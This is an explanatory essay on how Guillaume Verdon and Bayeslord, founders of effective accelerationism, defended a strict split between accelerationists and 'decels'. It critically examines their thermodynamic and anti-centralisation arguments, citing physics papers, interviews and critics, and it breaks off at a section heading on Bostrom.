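# How the founders of effective accelerationism defended a sharp divide between accelerationists and decelerationists

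## Who Verdon and Bayeslord are and what they founded

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a pro-technology movement that began on Twitter in the spring of 2022. Its supporters hold that technological growth is good, that artificial intelligence is the most important part of it, and that people should speed both up. The two founders who did the most to set out its doctrine are Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos", and a writer who uses the pseudonym Bayeslord.

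Both treated the choice between speeding up and slowing down as basic, and they sorted people by it. Verdon put this most bluntly in an interview at the end of December 2023 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He said people could either join the acceleration of civilisation or slow down, let go of technology and go back to the forest. "Those are the two paths forward, at least to me," he said. Nadia Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, quotes him describing the same division as the successor to the old fight between left and right: "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death."

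The founders' belief in a sharp divide is surprising, because most people with opinions about technology see no contradiction in wanting to speed up some technologies, such as vaccines, and slow down others, such as bioweapons. The founders therefore needed to argue that this middle position was untenable. They gave two arguments, one from thermodynamics and one from the danger of central control, and both reflect who the founders were and whom they were annoyed with.

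### The two founders

Verdon studied mathematics and physics at McGill and Waterloo, then worked at Google on quantum machine learning, the attempt to run learning algorithms on quantum computers. The investor Joe Lonsdale says in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* that Verdon led quantum deep learning at X, Alphabet's laboratory for long-shot projects, under Google co-founder Sergey Brin.

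Verdon told Fridman that, like many young physicists, he had wanted to describe the whole universe with a few equations, so he studied black holes and the early cosmos, which involve both the very large and the very small. He eventually decided that he had skipped the scales in between, those of proteins, liquids and daily life. The physics that matters most there is the thermodynamics of systems out of equilibrium, which keep their form only by taking in energy.

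This change of mind led to two projects. He left Alphabet, moved back in with his parents, sold his car, bought a stock of the chips on which AI models run, and started Extropic, a company that designs AI hardware around thermodynamic physics. Extropic had raised $14.1 million by December 2023, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023). He also opened an anonymous account to try applying the same physics to societies and economies. He said the two projects helped each other.

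Verdon, one of the leading opponents of slowing AI down, was also building an AI company. Readers tend to want this kind of information, though it doesn't refute anything he wrote. They didn't have it for a year and a half, because he kept his name, company and account separate until Forbes connected them in December 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported. He said he wanted readers to judge his ideas without reference to his job or record, and that secrecy was the habit where he had worked.

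Much less is public about Bayeslord. Verdon told Fridman that Bayeslord is a different person, that the two of them wrote the e/acc manifesto together, and that his co-founder was "still anonymous, luckily and hopefully forever". Both had appeared as anonymous founders on Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* in March 2023. That December, after Verdon's identity had become public, Bayeslord joined the podcast Upstream under the pseudonym. Verdon has been the public face of the movement since then. In the July 2026 interview *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, the physicist Steve Hsu introduces him simply as its founder.

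### How e/acc began

The founders gave their fullest account of how effective accelerationism began in a Twitter Space (a live audio room) with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in early 2023. A rough transcript is available as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. Bayeslord recalled talking with Verdon in such rooms at three or four in the morning, with perhaps five, ten or twenty people listening. Over a month or two they worked out what Bayeslord called a "latent belief structure" that many people already held but nobody had named.

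Verdon remembered the mood as less philosophical. "We started ripping on EAs and AI safety," he said, meaning effective altruists and researchers who try to keep AI from causing serious harm. The group also mocked the "hall monitors" who, in his view, wanted to run everyone else's life. Effective altruism was popular at the time, so the group decided to troll it.

The name dates from an exchange on 31 May 2022, which Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces. A user named @creatine_cycle announced that they had "just invented a new philosophy with the boys" and tagged @zestular, @BasedBeff (Verdon) and @bayeslord. @zestular, whose display name was "swarthy", replied with "e/acc" and "effective accelerationism". This fits Verdon's vaguer recollection that someone he called Zesty had come up with the name. He later admitted to Asparouhova that his own announcement was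 a bit of a "shitpost".

Verdon divided people into two sides almost from the start. On 1 June he tweeted that effective accelerationism is what happens when machine-learning engineers tire of technocrats who want to be AI's gatekeepers. He ended the tweet with "Help unleash the beast, or get out of the way."

Two different worries lay behind the joke. Verdon's was about morale. He told Andreessen's audience that talented friends had become depressed about the future after reading too much about AI doom, and that he had heard of some taking their own lives. He told Fridman that pessimism is "hyperstitious", meaning that people who believe the future will be bad make a bad future more likely. This belief helps explain why he saw so little neutral ground. If it is true, even a person who only worries, and never lobbies for a law or blocks a laboratory, makes a bad future more likely.

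But prophecies can be self-defeating as well as self-fulfilling. An engineer who predicts that a bridge will fall usually hopes someone will repair it, and people who warn about AI mostly do so for the same reason. Verdon's remark doesn't establish whether a given warning will paralyse people or prompt them to fix the problem, because that depends on the warning.

Bayeslord's worry was political. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future invention might make it easy for a few people to destroy civilisation. Bayeslord summarised Bostrom's remedy as a global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government, and feared that the wealth gathering around effective altruism, particularly Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, might bring about something like it. The summary was loose, as Bayeslord acknowledged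 by calling it "super paraphrasing". Bostrom argued that if the world is vulnerable in this way, stabilising it would take far stronger policing and global governance, which carry dangers of their own. A reader could still reasonably find that argument alarming.

### The founding texts

Swarthy wrote the first of them, a ten-point post on a personal Substack newsletter, also dated 31 May 2022. It starts from the goal of preserving "the light of consciousness", next to which it places a 2018 tweet where Elon Musk gives the same reason for settling other planets. Swarthy then argues that technology and markets, together "technocapital", are growing in power and that nobody can stop them. In swarthy's view, technology makes it easier to wipe out all conscious life, but attempts to stall progress are risky too. Swarthy adds that whoever first controls the settings of AI will have immense influence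 over the future of consciousness, and that people can still affect how the change arrives. The last point defines e/acc as ideas and practices that aim to make the "technocapital singularity" as likely as possible, so that consciousness can flourish afterwards. This singularity is the limit towards which swarthy thinks technology and markets drive each other.

In the post, swarthy claims both that the force is unstoppable and that people have agency over it. The obvious way to reconcile these claims is to say that people can change when and how the singularity comes but not whether it comes. But then those who want to slow down are also exercising the agency that swarthy celebrates, and the dispute is about how to use it. An AI safety researcher could also agree with a surprising amount of the list, including that technology makes extinction easier and that the first people to control advanced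 AI will hold enormous power. Those two claims are roughly the premises of AI safety, the field that the founders set out to mock.

Verdon and Bayeslord then published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on 10 July 2022, which is the text people usually mean by "the e/acc manifesto". It lists points from their conversations. It first explains in physical terms why life exists and grows. It then treats companies and states as organisms made of many agents, and describes capitalism as the process that gives resources to the organisms that prove useful.

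Verdon and Bayeslord's aims include acknowledging this process of adaptation and helping it accelerate "rather than attempt to decelerate it", and carrying intelligence beyond the human body and beyond the solar system, where most of the energy is. They close with replies to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly whatever people can. They also name an opponent more precisely than they usually did when speaking, singling out the "anti-AGI factions of EA" rather than effective altruism (EA) as a whole.

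None of this is easy to read, and Bayeslord thought that had helped. Bayeslord told Andreessen that the founders were busy and did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, a forum where people concerned about AI risk argue at length. So they published only bare principles and trusted sympathetic readers to understand. "Minimizing legibility helped minimize the attack surface area," Bayeslord said, borrowing a computer security term for the parts of a system that are exposed to attack. Bayeslord called the experiment unintentional, so this was more a benefit the founders noticed afterwards and were pleased with than a plan.

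Spreading the doctrine across point-form notes, tweets and late-night talk also had drawbacks. Critics have to piece it together themselves, and a founder can always reply that they have done so wrongly. Where the doctrine was unclear, outsiders read their fears into it. Asparouhova reports that the musician Grimes told the founders in another Twitter Space, "You are freaking people out," and warned that they were driving nonprofits to agitate for regulation.

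### What e/acc took from Nick Land

The word "accelerationism" is older than the movement and has a darker history. Its best-known theorist is Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at Warwick in the 1990s. Land saw capitalism as an autonomous force that breaks up existing social orders and builds machine intelligence, regardless of the effect on the people who take part. In a footnote to the *Notes*, Verdon and Bayeslord credit him with the idea that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. Andreessen gave their audience a plainer version. He said that science, technology and financial markets locked together a few centuries ago, and that a modern company, made of people and machines working towards a goal, "is kind of like a crude AI". Verdon also uses Land's word "hyperstition" for beliefs that help to make themselves true.

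The founders mainly changed Land's judgment of the machine. Andreessen recalled that in Land's picture humanity looks like the slave of the machine. In e/acc, the machine benefits people, and they can take part in it and expect a reward. Verdon explained that "effective" in the name means finding the work through which you can add most to the techno-capital machine, which will then reward you. The founders kept most of Land's forecast, including the idea that intelligence leaves biology behind, since the *Notes* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

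Writers closer to the older accelerationism were unimpressed. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses the movement as a rebranding of neoliberal market optimism. That is fair to much of the *Notes*, where the arguments about markets and planners would have been familiar to an economist in 1950. It is less fair to the rest, which includes a hope for minds without human bodies that market optimists don't usually share.

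### Whom the founders opposed

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find out how to do the most good. Much of its money goes to causes such as global health, but one wing gives great weight to the interests of future generations, and by 2022 that wing had made AI a leading concern. It argues that developers may build systems more capable than people before they know how to give those systems the goals they intend, and that a system with the wrong goals could cause human extinction. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations, so on this view even a modest chance of it justifies a great deal of caution.

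The research behind this argument had gone on for years with little notice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to the risks of AI in 2005, and LessWrong grew out of a blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006. Asparouhova calls AI safety in this period a cottage field that wealthy people in tech supported much as a financier might support the arts.

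ChatGPT's success in late 2022 ended the obscurity. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, asked AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly, and they called for new systems of auditing, certification and monitoring. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. In May the Center for AI Safety published a short statement about the "risk of extinction from AI", and leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it.

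The founders named their movement ten months before the pause letter appeared, so at first they were opposing a mood, and the kind of control they expected to follow from it, rather than a proposal to stop. The letter later gave them a specific demand to oppose, although a much narrower one than their language suggested. It called for a six-month pause on one kind of system and did not cover medicine, energy, rockets or the AI models already in use.

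Émile Torres, a critic of both accelerationists and decelerationists, argues in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that the two camps would sit an inch apart on a large map of ideologies. In Torres's view, both look forward to a vast technological future and disagree mainly about how to get there safely. Bayeslord grew tired of hearing that e/acc was against alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want. "We think reliability engineering is valuable work," Bayeslord wrote, but added that the "apocalyptoids" and the power-hungry should lose.

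Musk is the hardest case for the founders' way of sorting people. Swarthy had set Musk's words beside the first principle of the first e/acc text. In the conversation with Andreessen, Verdon presented him as the man who had understood what civilisation needs over the long run and had built it. Then Musk signed the pause letter. A founder could sensibly reply that Musk was an accelerationist about rockets and had gone wrong about AI, but the founder would then be classifying one man's opinions on each technology instead of dividing people into two kinds.

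## The argument from thermodynamics

The founders' first argument for sorting people into two sides comes from physics. Verdon and Bayeslord set it out in the *Notes* as a string of bullet points, which reduce to seven steps:

1. Matter that receives a supply of energy rearranges itself to capture that energy, and to preserve and copy its own form. This is "dissipative adaptation", a hypothesis of the physicist Jeremy England.
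2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it to more entropy (a measure of how far energy has spread out).
3. Life copies itself because more copies use up free energy faster, which makes evolution a special case of the same principle.
4. Intelligence is another case, on a shorter timescale. It lets an organism spot patterns that help it find resources.
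5. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many agents. Under capitalism they compete, and resources go to the ones that are useful to civilisation.
6. The future is thus biased towards bigger and smarter civilisations that find and use more energy.
7. People should recognise this process and "help its acceleration rather than attempt to decelerate it".

Only the opening steps are physics, in that a laboratory could check them. The middle steps extend the physics to animals, minds and firms by analogy, and the last is advice. Verdon and Bayeslord first describe matter as converting free energy to entropy, but when they reach civilisation they describe it as converting free energy to "utility". Entropy is a measurable physical quantity, whereas utility is an economist's word for what people want, so a warehouse fire produces plenty of entropy but very little utility.

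### Why the argument leaves only two directions

If the argument works, civilisation's growth is a single process with a single speed, and everything a person does either raises or lowers that speed. Vaccines, rockets and chatbots can then all be judged by their effect on it. This is how Verdon could describe just two paths when he spoke to Fridman, leaving out everyone who wants more of some technologies and less of others.

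Even on those terms, growing faster today may not produce a larger civilisation later. Suppose one civilisation grows by 3% a year with a 1% yearly risk of destroying itself, and another grows by 2.5% a year with no such risk. After a century, the fast civilisation will be about nineteen times its original size if it survives, but its chance of surviving is only 37%, so its expected size is about seven times the original. The cautious civilisation will be almost twelve times its original size. These numbers are invented, and the fast civilisation would have the larger expected size if its yearly risk were below about half a percent. But a founder who cares about long-run growth needs some view of the risk before classing a cautious engineer as an accelerationist or a decelerationist.

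### What the Crooks relation compares

The exponential in the founders' argument comes from a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It applies to small systems, such as a molecule in water, that an outside force pushes around while their surroundings jostle them at random. Imagine filming one path that the molecule takes and then playing the film backwards. Crooks related the probability of the path to the probability of its reverse, with the outside force also running backwards:

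probability of path / probability of reverse path = exp(Q / kT)

Here Q is the heat that the molecule releases into the water, T is the temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. kT is roughly the energy that random jostling gives one molecule. A path that releases 5 kT of heat is about 148 times as likely as its reverse, and a path that releases 10 kT is about 22,000 times as likely. Everyday processes release far more heat than this, which is why nobody sees a broken cup reassemble itself.

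Verdon went much further on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said that configurations of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and dissipating heat are "exponentially more likely", and that the universe is therefore biased towards certain futures. But the Crooks relation compares the probability of a path with that of the same path run backwards, so it doesn't establish which of two different futures is more likely.

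Suppose a system can reach state A by a path that releases 10 kT of heat, or state B by a path that releases 5 kT. The path to A has a one-in-a-million chance and the path to B a one-in-a-hundred chance. Both can obey the Crooks relation, which only requires the reverse of each path to be rarer than the path itself, by a factor of about 22,000 for A and 148 for B. Yet the system is ten thousand times as likely to take the path to B, which releases less heat. Similarly, a log in a woodshed would release a great deal of heat by burning, but it can sit there for years because it needs a match or another source of heat to get it over the energy barrier between wood and ash.

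Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, relays this objection from an anonymous referee, who pointed out that a path may be more likely than its own reverse without being more likely than "completely different routes" from the same starting point. Marsh is broadly enthusiastic about England's work, but calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" because its link to physical systems is unclear.

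*Non-dissipative effects in nonequilibrium systems* (2016) describes an example in which heat does not determine which state a system occupies most. The system moves around a loop of three states, and an outside drive pushes it in one direction. Every forward step releases the same heat. The system spends a third of its time in each state when the drive is off, but once the drive is on, the time it spends in each depends on how easily it can leave. If the drive is strong enough to make backward steps negligible, and the system leaves one state at a tenth of the rate it leaves the other two, it will spend about 83% of its time in that state.

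Verdon and Bayeslord also attribute their exponential to a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", but no single theorem has that name. Chris Jarzynski's 1997 equality relates the work done over many runs of a process to the difference in free energy between two equilibrium states. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem is older, and relates a system's spontaneous fluctuations near equilibrium to its response to a small push. These results are related, and Jarzynski's follows from Crooks's, so the name may be a physicist's shorthand. However, none of them ranks rival futures by the heat they give off.

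### England's hypothesis and the evidence for it

England did take on the harder question of rival futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered a driven system that could end up in either of two states, and derived an expression for the odds. In words, the logarithm of those odds is

difference in internal entropy + difference in ease of return + difference in average heat released − difference in the fluctuations of that heat

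An outcome with higher internal entropy is more likely because more arrangements of the same particles can produce it. An outcome is also more likely if the system can easily return from it to its starting state, because the same low barriers make the outcome easier to reach. Releasing more heat on average also makes an outcome more likely, but a path that releases a lot of heat erratically may be less likely than one that releases less heat reliably. Verdon and Bayeslord in effect kept the term for average heat and dropped the terms for internal entropy, ease of return and variability in heat.

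Perunov and colleagues illustrated the heat term with a particle that can hop left or right over barriers of equal height. They drove the left side so that its barrier rose and fell. If the barriers are 10 kT high, the particle is 148 times as likely to hop left as right at the most favourable moment of the cycle, and a leftward hop at that moment releases 5 kT of heat while a rightward hop releases none. So the more likely outcome can also be the one that releases more heat, as the founders hoped. But Perunov and colleagues had to design the drive carefully to make the return hops equally likely from both sides. They argue that a large collection of particles has so many possible arrangements that plenty will be equally easy to reach, and that the heat released will then determine which of those are more likely. That is plausible, but it would have to be tested for any given system.

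They also stress that their argument doesn't depend on self-replication or natural selection. This gives some support to the founders' idea that evolution is a special case of something wider, but less to the claim that the universe favours whatever replicates best.

England's group later tested the hypothesis in a simulation, described in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* (Kachman, Owen and England, 2017). They put 20 particles on a line in a viscous fluid, let springs form and break between them at random, and shook one particle at a fixed frequency. The springs could connect the particles in very roughly 10^39 patterns. When stretched springs were made less likely to break, the particles settled into networks that vibrated in tune with the shaking and absorbed more energy than random networks did. When stretched springs were made more likely to break,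 the networks that vibrated in tune broke apart, and the remnants absorbed less energy than random networks did.

Kachman and colleagues count both results as dissipative adaptation, because in both cases a history of absorbing energy shaped the structure that remained. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it conflicts with the *Notes*, in which adaptation always means capturing more energy. The result that supports the founders also came from the less familiar kind of bond, since, as Kachman and colleagues acknowledge, a molecular bond under strain is expected to break sooner.

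The hypothesis has not become an established law since then. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) still calls it a hypothesis, and allows that adapted structures may be especially good either at absorbing work or at avoiding it. According to *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017), principles that pick out a state by its maximum or minimum entropy production generally hold only near equilibrium, and living things are not near equilibrium. *Entropy and Frenesy* (2026) holds that finding out whether life is the preferred state of a planet requires studying the transitions between a lifeless planet and a living one, not just comparing the two.

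Other physicists' views are closer to the founders'. *Dissipation-driven selection in non-equilibrium chemical networks* (2019) describes simple reactions in which a temperature difference keeps high-energy states populated, and concludes that selection there is a necessary consequence of thermodynamics. But the selected states are those on the fastest reaction pathways, so the outcome still depends on reaction rates. *A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that driven matter overwhelmingly favours evolving replicators once it passes certain thresholds. It proposes feeding RNA building blocks into a reactor and measuring the heat. If replicators take over, the logarithm of the power dissipated should stop rising in a straight line and curve upwards. A positive result would support the founders' account of why life copies itself.

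Even if England's theory holds, it is a result about chemistry. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts his derivation and examines where it applies. The theory covers systems that exchange heat with their surroundings and receive useful energy from outside, such as a shaken dish of bacteria, or the Earth under the Sun. The universe as a whole has no known outside source of energy, so the theory doesn't apply to it and can't support a claim that "the universe favours" anything. Verdon and Bayeslord also never specify what would count as the heat, the temperature or the barriers for a company.

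The essay also questions whether life does much to increase a planet's dissipation. Verdon correctly told Fridman that people produce heat far more efficiently than a rock of similar mass. But sunlight that misses a tree warms the soil instead, so the planet gives off about the same heat either way, apart from differences in how much light the ground reflects. Lifeless Mercury intercepts roughly as much solar energy as the Earth because, although smaller, it is much closer to the Sun.

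### Fisher's theorem and the value of variance

The *Notes* also draw on biology. Verdon and Bayeslord prefer competition to central planning partly because of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In their version, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They infer that a society has to maintain variance to stay adaptable.

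In a simple example, fitness is the number of offspring each member leaves, and offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly. Two groups of equal size have fitness 0.8 and 1.2, so mean fitness is 1 and the variance is 0.04. In the next generation, the weaker group makes up 40% of the population and the stronger group 60%, so mean fitness rises to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.04. If the groups start at 0.9 and 1.1 instead, the variance is 0.01 and mean fitness rises to 1.01, so a quarter of the variance produces a quarter of the improvement.

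The founders are right so far, but the theorem concerns the speed of improvement, and a population can improve quickly because much of it is doing badly. Two equal groups with fitness 1.0 and 1.2 have an average of 1.1, which rises only to about 1.109 a generation later. They improve more slowly than the groups at 0.8 and 1.2, but their average stays higher for the first four generations, and their total numbers stay higher permanently. Selection also uses up the variance it depends on. After enough generations almost everyone has fitness 1.2, the equivalent of a monopoly in a market, and improvement stops unless new variants appear.

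The calculation also assumes that the environment stays the same. Suppose that conditions change after one generation and the two groups swap fitness. The group that had grown to 60% now has fitness 0.8, and the average falls to 0.96, below where it began. Accounting for such changes partly helps the founders' case, since a population that had kept only the formerly fitter group would now average 0.8, and diversity therefore offers some protection against unexpected changes.

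A variant that destroys the whole population is a harder case for the founders. Fisher's theorem assigns each group its own fitness, so a bad variant dwindles while the rest survive. It doesn't cover a variant that does well for several generations and then kills everyone. Trying many things and keeping what works is an excellent way to find a restaurant or a chip design, because a failure mostly hurts the people who chose it. People who worry about extinction from AI may be wrong to think that a failure of advanced AI could hurt everyone, but Fisher's theorem can't be used to refute them.

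### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the physics and biology were sound, the founders would still need to get from how the world tends to go to how people should act, a step that philosophers have distrusted since David Hume in the eighteenth century. The *Notes* make this step by saying that effective accelerationism aims to follow the "will of the universe". A reader replied in the comments with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the ecosystem. Decay is as much a thermodynamic process as growth, and people regularly resist it.

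Verdon gave a better version of the argument to Fridman. He said adaptation based on thermodynamics got us here, "that process is good", and we should keep it going. Adding a value judgment to the physics closes the logical gap, but the moral conclusion now depends on that judgment, and people can ask what makes the process good. Part of Verdon's own answer is that consciousness is precious. Anyone who agrees has a reason to slow down any part of the process that might replace conscious beings with unconscious ones.

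Verdon and Bayeslord anticipated this worry, writing in the *Notes* that nobody needs to fear "zombie" forms of higher intelligence because these would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. They do not derive this claim, and neither the Crooks relation nor England's papers distinguish conscious from unconscious matter.

Verdon also defended growth as a better target than happiness, which he takes to be the aim of effective altruists. He said that people who maximise good feelings might end up worrying about pain on shrimp farms or scrolling TikTok forever, whereas physical energy is objective and hard to game. Energy is easier to measure than happiness, but a country could raise its score by wasting it, for example by heating the desert. The LessWrong essay compares judging a civilisation by its entropy to judging a chef's meal by the excrement it becomes. It adds that dropping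 matter into a black hole produces far more entropy than feeding it to bacteria. The essay's objections apply more strongly to the *Notes*, where the founders speak of converting energy to entropy, than to Verdon's later measure, the energy that a civilisation harnesses.

When Fridman asked whether one should be sceptical of reducing human life to an equation, Verdon compared thermodynamics to gravity. He said people must obey gravity whether or not they believe in it, and that thermodynamics "is there whether we like it or not". This is true of the second law, but it doesn't support the advice to accelerate. Gravity doesn't imply that people should fall faster, and engineers use their understanding of it to build stairs and aircraft. Verdon's comparison also assumes that a bias towards growing civilisations is as well established as gravity, when even England's hypothesis about driven particles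 is not.

### Inevitable growth and self-fulfilling pessimism

The gravity comparison raises another difficulty. If growth is a law of nature, the people the founders called "decels", short for decelerationists, can't do much harm, and the founders had little reason to campaign against them.

Verdon's answer is hyperstition, his idea that belief changes the odds. He told Fridman that social media algorithms were spreading pessimism about technology in late 2021 and early 2022. He added that, according to physics, the future will be better and grander "statistically", "and we can make it so." He said explicitly that civilisation's course is not fixed. On this view, nature favours growth, and people's beliefs can strengthen that tendency or partly undo it.

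That is coherent, and some beliefs do work this way. Depositors who fear that a sound bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. If enough engineers and investors expect stagnation, they will build less and cause it. But the founders most wanted to fight the fear that AI will kill everyone, and that fear, like the engineer's fear about the bridge, tends to prompt precautions. These precautions might still greatly reduce growth, but that loss can be weighed against their benefits in the ordinary way.

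Verdon is perhaps best read as saying that growth is inevitable somewhere in the universe, but not necessarily in our civilisation. Civilisations that grow will inherit the universe, but any particular one can drop out, which fits his remark that people who don't join the acceleration will "get left behind". On this reading, decels could stop our civilisation from growing, even though they couldn't stop growth in the universe as a whole. Unfortunately, physics then no longer provides the reassurance it was supposed to. The universe's bias towards growth is equally consistent with humanity disappearing while its machines go on growing, the outcome feared by "doomers", the founders' word for people who expect AI to destroy humanity.

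### Chaos and the probability of doom

Fridman asked Verdon for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI eventually kills all or most humans. Verdon declined to give one. He said a proper estimate would have to cover every possible future, and people oversample the frightening ones because evolution rewarded fear. He also argued that small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system. An error that doubles at each step, for example, is about a thousand times larger after ten steps. Verdon said that if doomers could forecast so well, they would be rich from trading stocks.

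This warning against false precision is sound, but in the same answer Verdon said that the laws of physics are "the only prior we have" and that they imply the system will tend to grow. He was rejecting forecasts of ruin because the future is too chaotic, while treating it as orderly enough to forecast growth.

The two claims don't have to conflict. A physicist can't follow each molecule in a gas but can predict its pressure very well, and Verdon could say that growth is like the pressure. But physicists have a theory that links molecules to pressure and a long record of successful predictions, and nobody has either for civilisations. Whether humanity survives is also just as broad a question as whether civilisation grows, so chaos gives no reason to answer one and refuse the other.

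In practice Verdon didn't refuse. Moments later he compared probabilities, telling Fridman that a few people gaining control of AI had, in his view, a "much higher likelihood" than scenarios out of science fiction. He also said that he asks doomers to trace the chain of events leading to disaster and give a good probability for each step. That request is fair, and doomers could ask him to do the same for the chain from driven particles to a flourishing human civilisation.

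## The label "decel" and the argument that slowing down means central control

The founders' second argument is based on Verdon's fear that a few people will gain control of AI. He and Bayeslord held that people who want to slow technology down are mostly trying to control it. They called such people "decels", which makes a view about the pace of technology sound like a type of person.

### How the founders used the word

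In July 2022, Verdon and Bayeslord's *Notes* addressed "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists", a phrase that describes people by their opinions. By the Twitter Space with Andreessen in March 2023, Verdon was talking about a "decel psyop", according to the rough diyhpl.us transcript. "Psyop" is short for psychological operation, the military term for manipulating what people believe. On the Lex Fridman Podcast that December, he said that Musk spoke of a "mind virus" and that e/acc called it the "decel mind virus complex". In a year and a half, the founders had gone from answering a proposal to calling it a virus. Verdon also called e/acc an optimistic virus, so he may have meant the word less harshly than it sounds.

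It is unclear who coined "decel". Wiktionary's only dated quotation is from November 2023, eight months after Verdon used the word in the Space. Wiktionary treats it as a shortening of "decelerationist", while Torres, in Truthdig, presumes it is a play on "incel", slang for an involuntarily celibate man. Torres's reading is plausible, since Verdon also said "doomercel" in the Space, and Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* lists "safetycels" among the labels in use.

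The word "decelerationist" is older than e/acc. Wiktionary's entry for it quotes a 2014 book by Jason M. Adams about followers of the economist E. F. Schumacher, who hoped that slower, more local democracy would make national and global economic structures irrelevant. These decelerationists wanted less central power, which counts against the claim that slowing down and seeking control go together.

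The founders applied the label widely. In the Space, they meant effective altruists, AI safety researchers, would-be regulators and the rationalist community around LessWrong. Speaking to Fridman, Verdon extended the criticism to the degrowth movement, German greens who had campaigned against nuclear power, and the thinking behind the OpenAI board's brief removal of Sam Altman as chief executive. Amjad Masad, head of the programming platform Replit, told the Space that decels are typically rich people isolated from society.

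Few of these people would accept the name. The economics writer Noah Smith, who uses it in Noahpinion's *Don't be a decel*, concedes this but says that their attitudes slow progress anyway. That claim about effects needs evidence for each group. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) defines a decel more narrowly, as someone who thinks AI and other new technologies are moving dangerously fast and should be slowed deliberately. In its example sentence, from TechCrunch, decels "are still in favor of building new AI tech" and only want more care, a position that Verdon's choice between acceleration and the forest leaves out.

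### Why the founders equated slowing down with control

The political argument, which begins with the limits of planning, is better than the label. Verdon and Bayeslord write in the *Notes* that technocrats usually rely on "low-order models" of what their rules will do. A first-order model extends a straight line from the present, and a second-order model lets the line bend once.

Suppose a tax at rate t shrinks the taxed activity to 1 − t of its former size, so that revenue is t(1 − t) times that size. If the activity was originally worth 100, a 10% tax raises 9, and the next percentage point adds about 0.8. A planner who assumes that every further point will add the same amount will expect a 60% tax to raise 49, but it will raise 24.

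A second-order model gets this simple case exactly right. The founders reply that societies are chaotic and keep changing, and that planners see only part of them. They add that even total surveillance wouldn't help, because no model that people can understand would be rich enough.

Bayeslord conceded in the Space that planning for tomorrow or next week might be feasible, but called planning for thousands or millions of years "laughable". This is a good objection to blueprints for the far future, but a weak one to a six-month pause or a safety test before release, which require forecasts over months.

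The founders also argued that hierarchies are fragile because corruption at the top harms everything below. Speaking to Fridman, Verdon compared the problem to quantum error correction, in which engineers spread information across many parts of a machine so that damage to one part doesn't destroy the information. Suppose a single ruler has a 10% chance of being corrupt. If five people each independently have that same chance and decide by majority vote, the probability that at least three are corrupt, enough to control the vote, is about 0.9%.

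But this protection works only if honest people can overrule corrupt ones. If each of the five can do irreversible harm alone, one corrupt person is enough, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is 41%. Spreading power out is therefore an excellent defence against tyrants but does little to protect against a weapon that anybody can use. Most of the dispute between the founders and their opponents is about whether advanced AI more closely resembles a tyrant or such a weapon.

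Verdon completed the argument in the Space by appealing to variance. He thought Fisher's theorem showed that a society needs this diversity to adapt quickly. He argued that a uniform society is easier to steer, so people who want control will suppress variance, which slows everything down. People who want to slow things down must likewise "kill the variance and regulate everything". He concluded that deceleration and vying for control "are strongly correlated and they are the same goal".

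Verdon's example was COVID. China set one policy from the top, whereas American states tried different ones and, he said, found the best trade-off faster. People do learn things from local experiments that they can't learn from a single policy. But he described the trade-off as one between economic growth and "appeasing worried people", which leaves out the people who died. Infections also crossed state lines, so one state's experiment could harm residents of a state that had chosen a different policy.

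Slowing down and seeking control may be strongly correlated without being the same goal. Someone may want a slower pace and reluctantly accept regulation as the means. Governments have also used central control to speed technology up. The Manhattan Project put nuclear research under American military direction to build a bomb as fast as possible.

Verdon also accepted some hierarchy. He told Fridman that companies work best with nested levels of control, where workers adjust their tasks daily and a manager with a wider view checks in weekly. A country could follow the same design by leaving nearly everything to local choice and keeping a few national rules for dangers that cross borders. His argument against a government that tries to run everything is compatible with such rules.

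Verdon would probably answer that the rules won't stay few. He warned Fridman that safety is "the perfect cover for centralization of power", because someone can always demand another nine, moving from 99.9% safe to 99.99%. For most risks, people eventually stop asking for more because each added nine helps less. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes 0.9 percentage points of risk, and the next nine removes only 0.09. But someone who counts the loss of all future generations may think even 0.09 points is worth an enormous sacrifice. Verdon's warning therefore applies most strongly to the wing of effective altruism that he most disliked.

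### What Bostrom recommends

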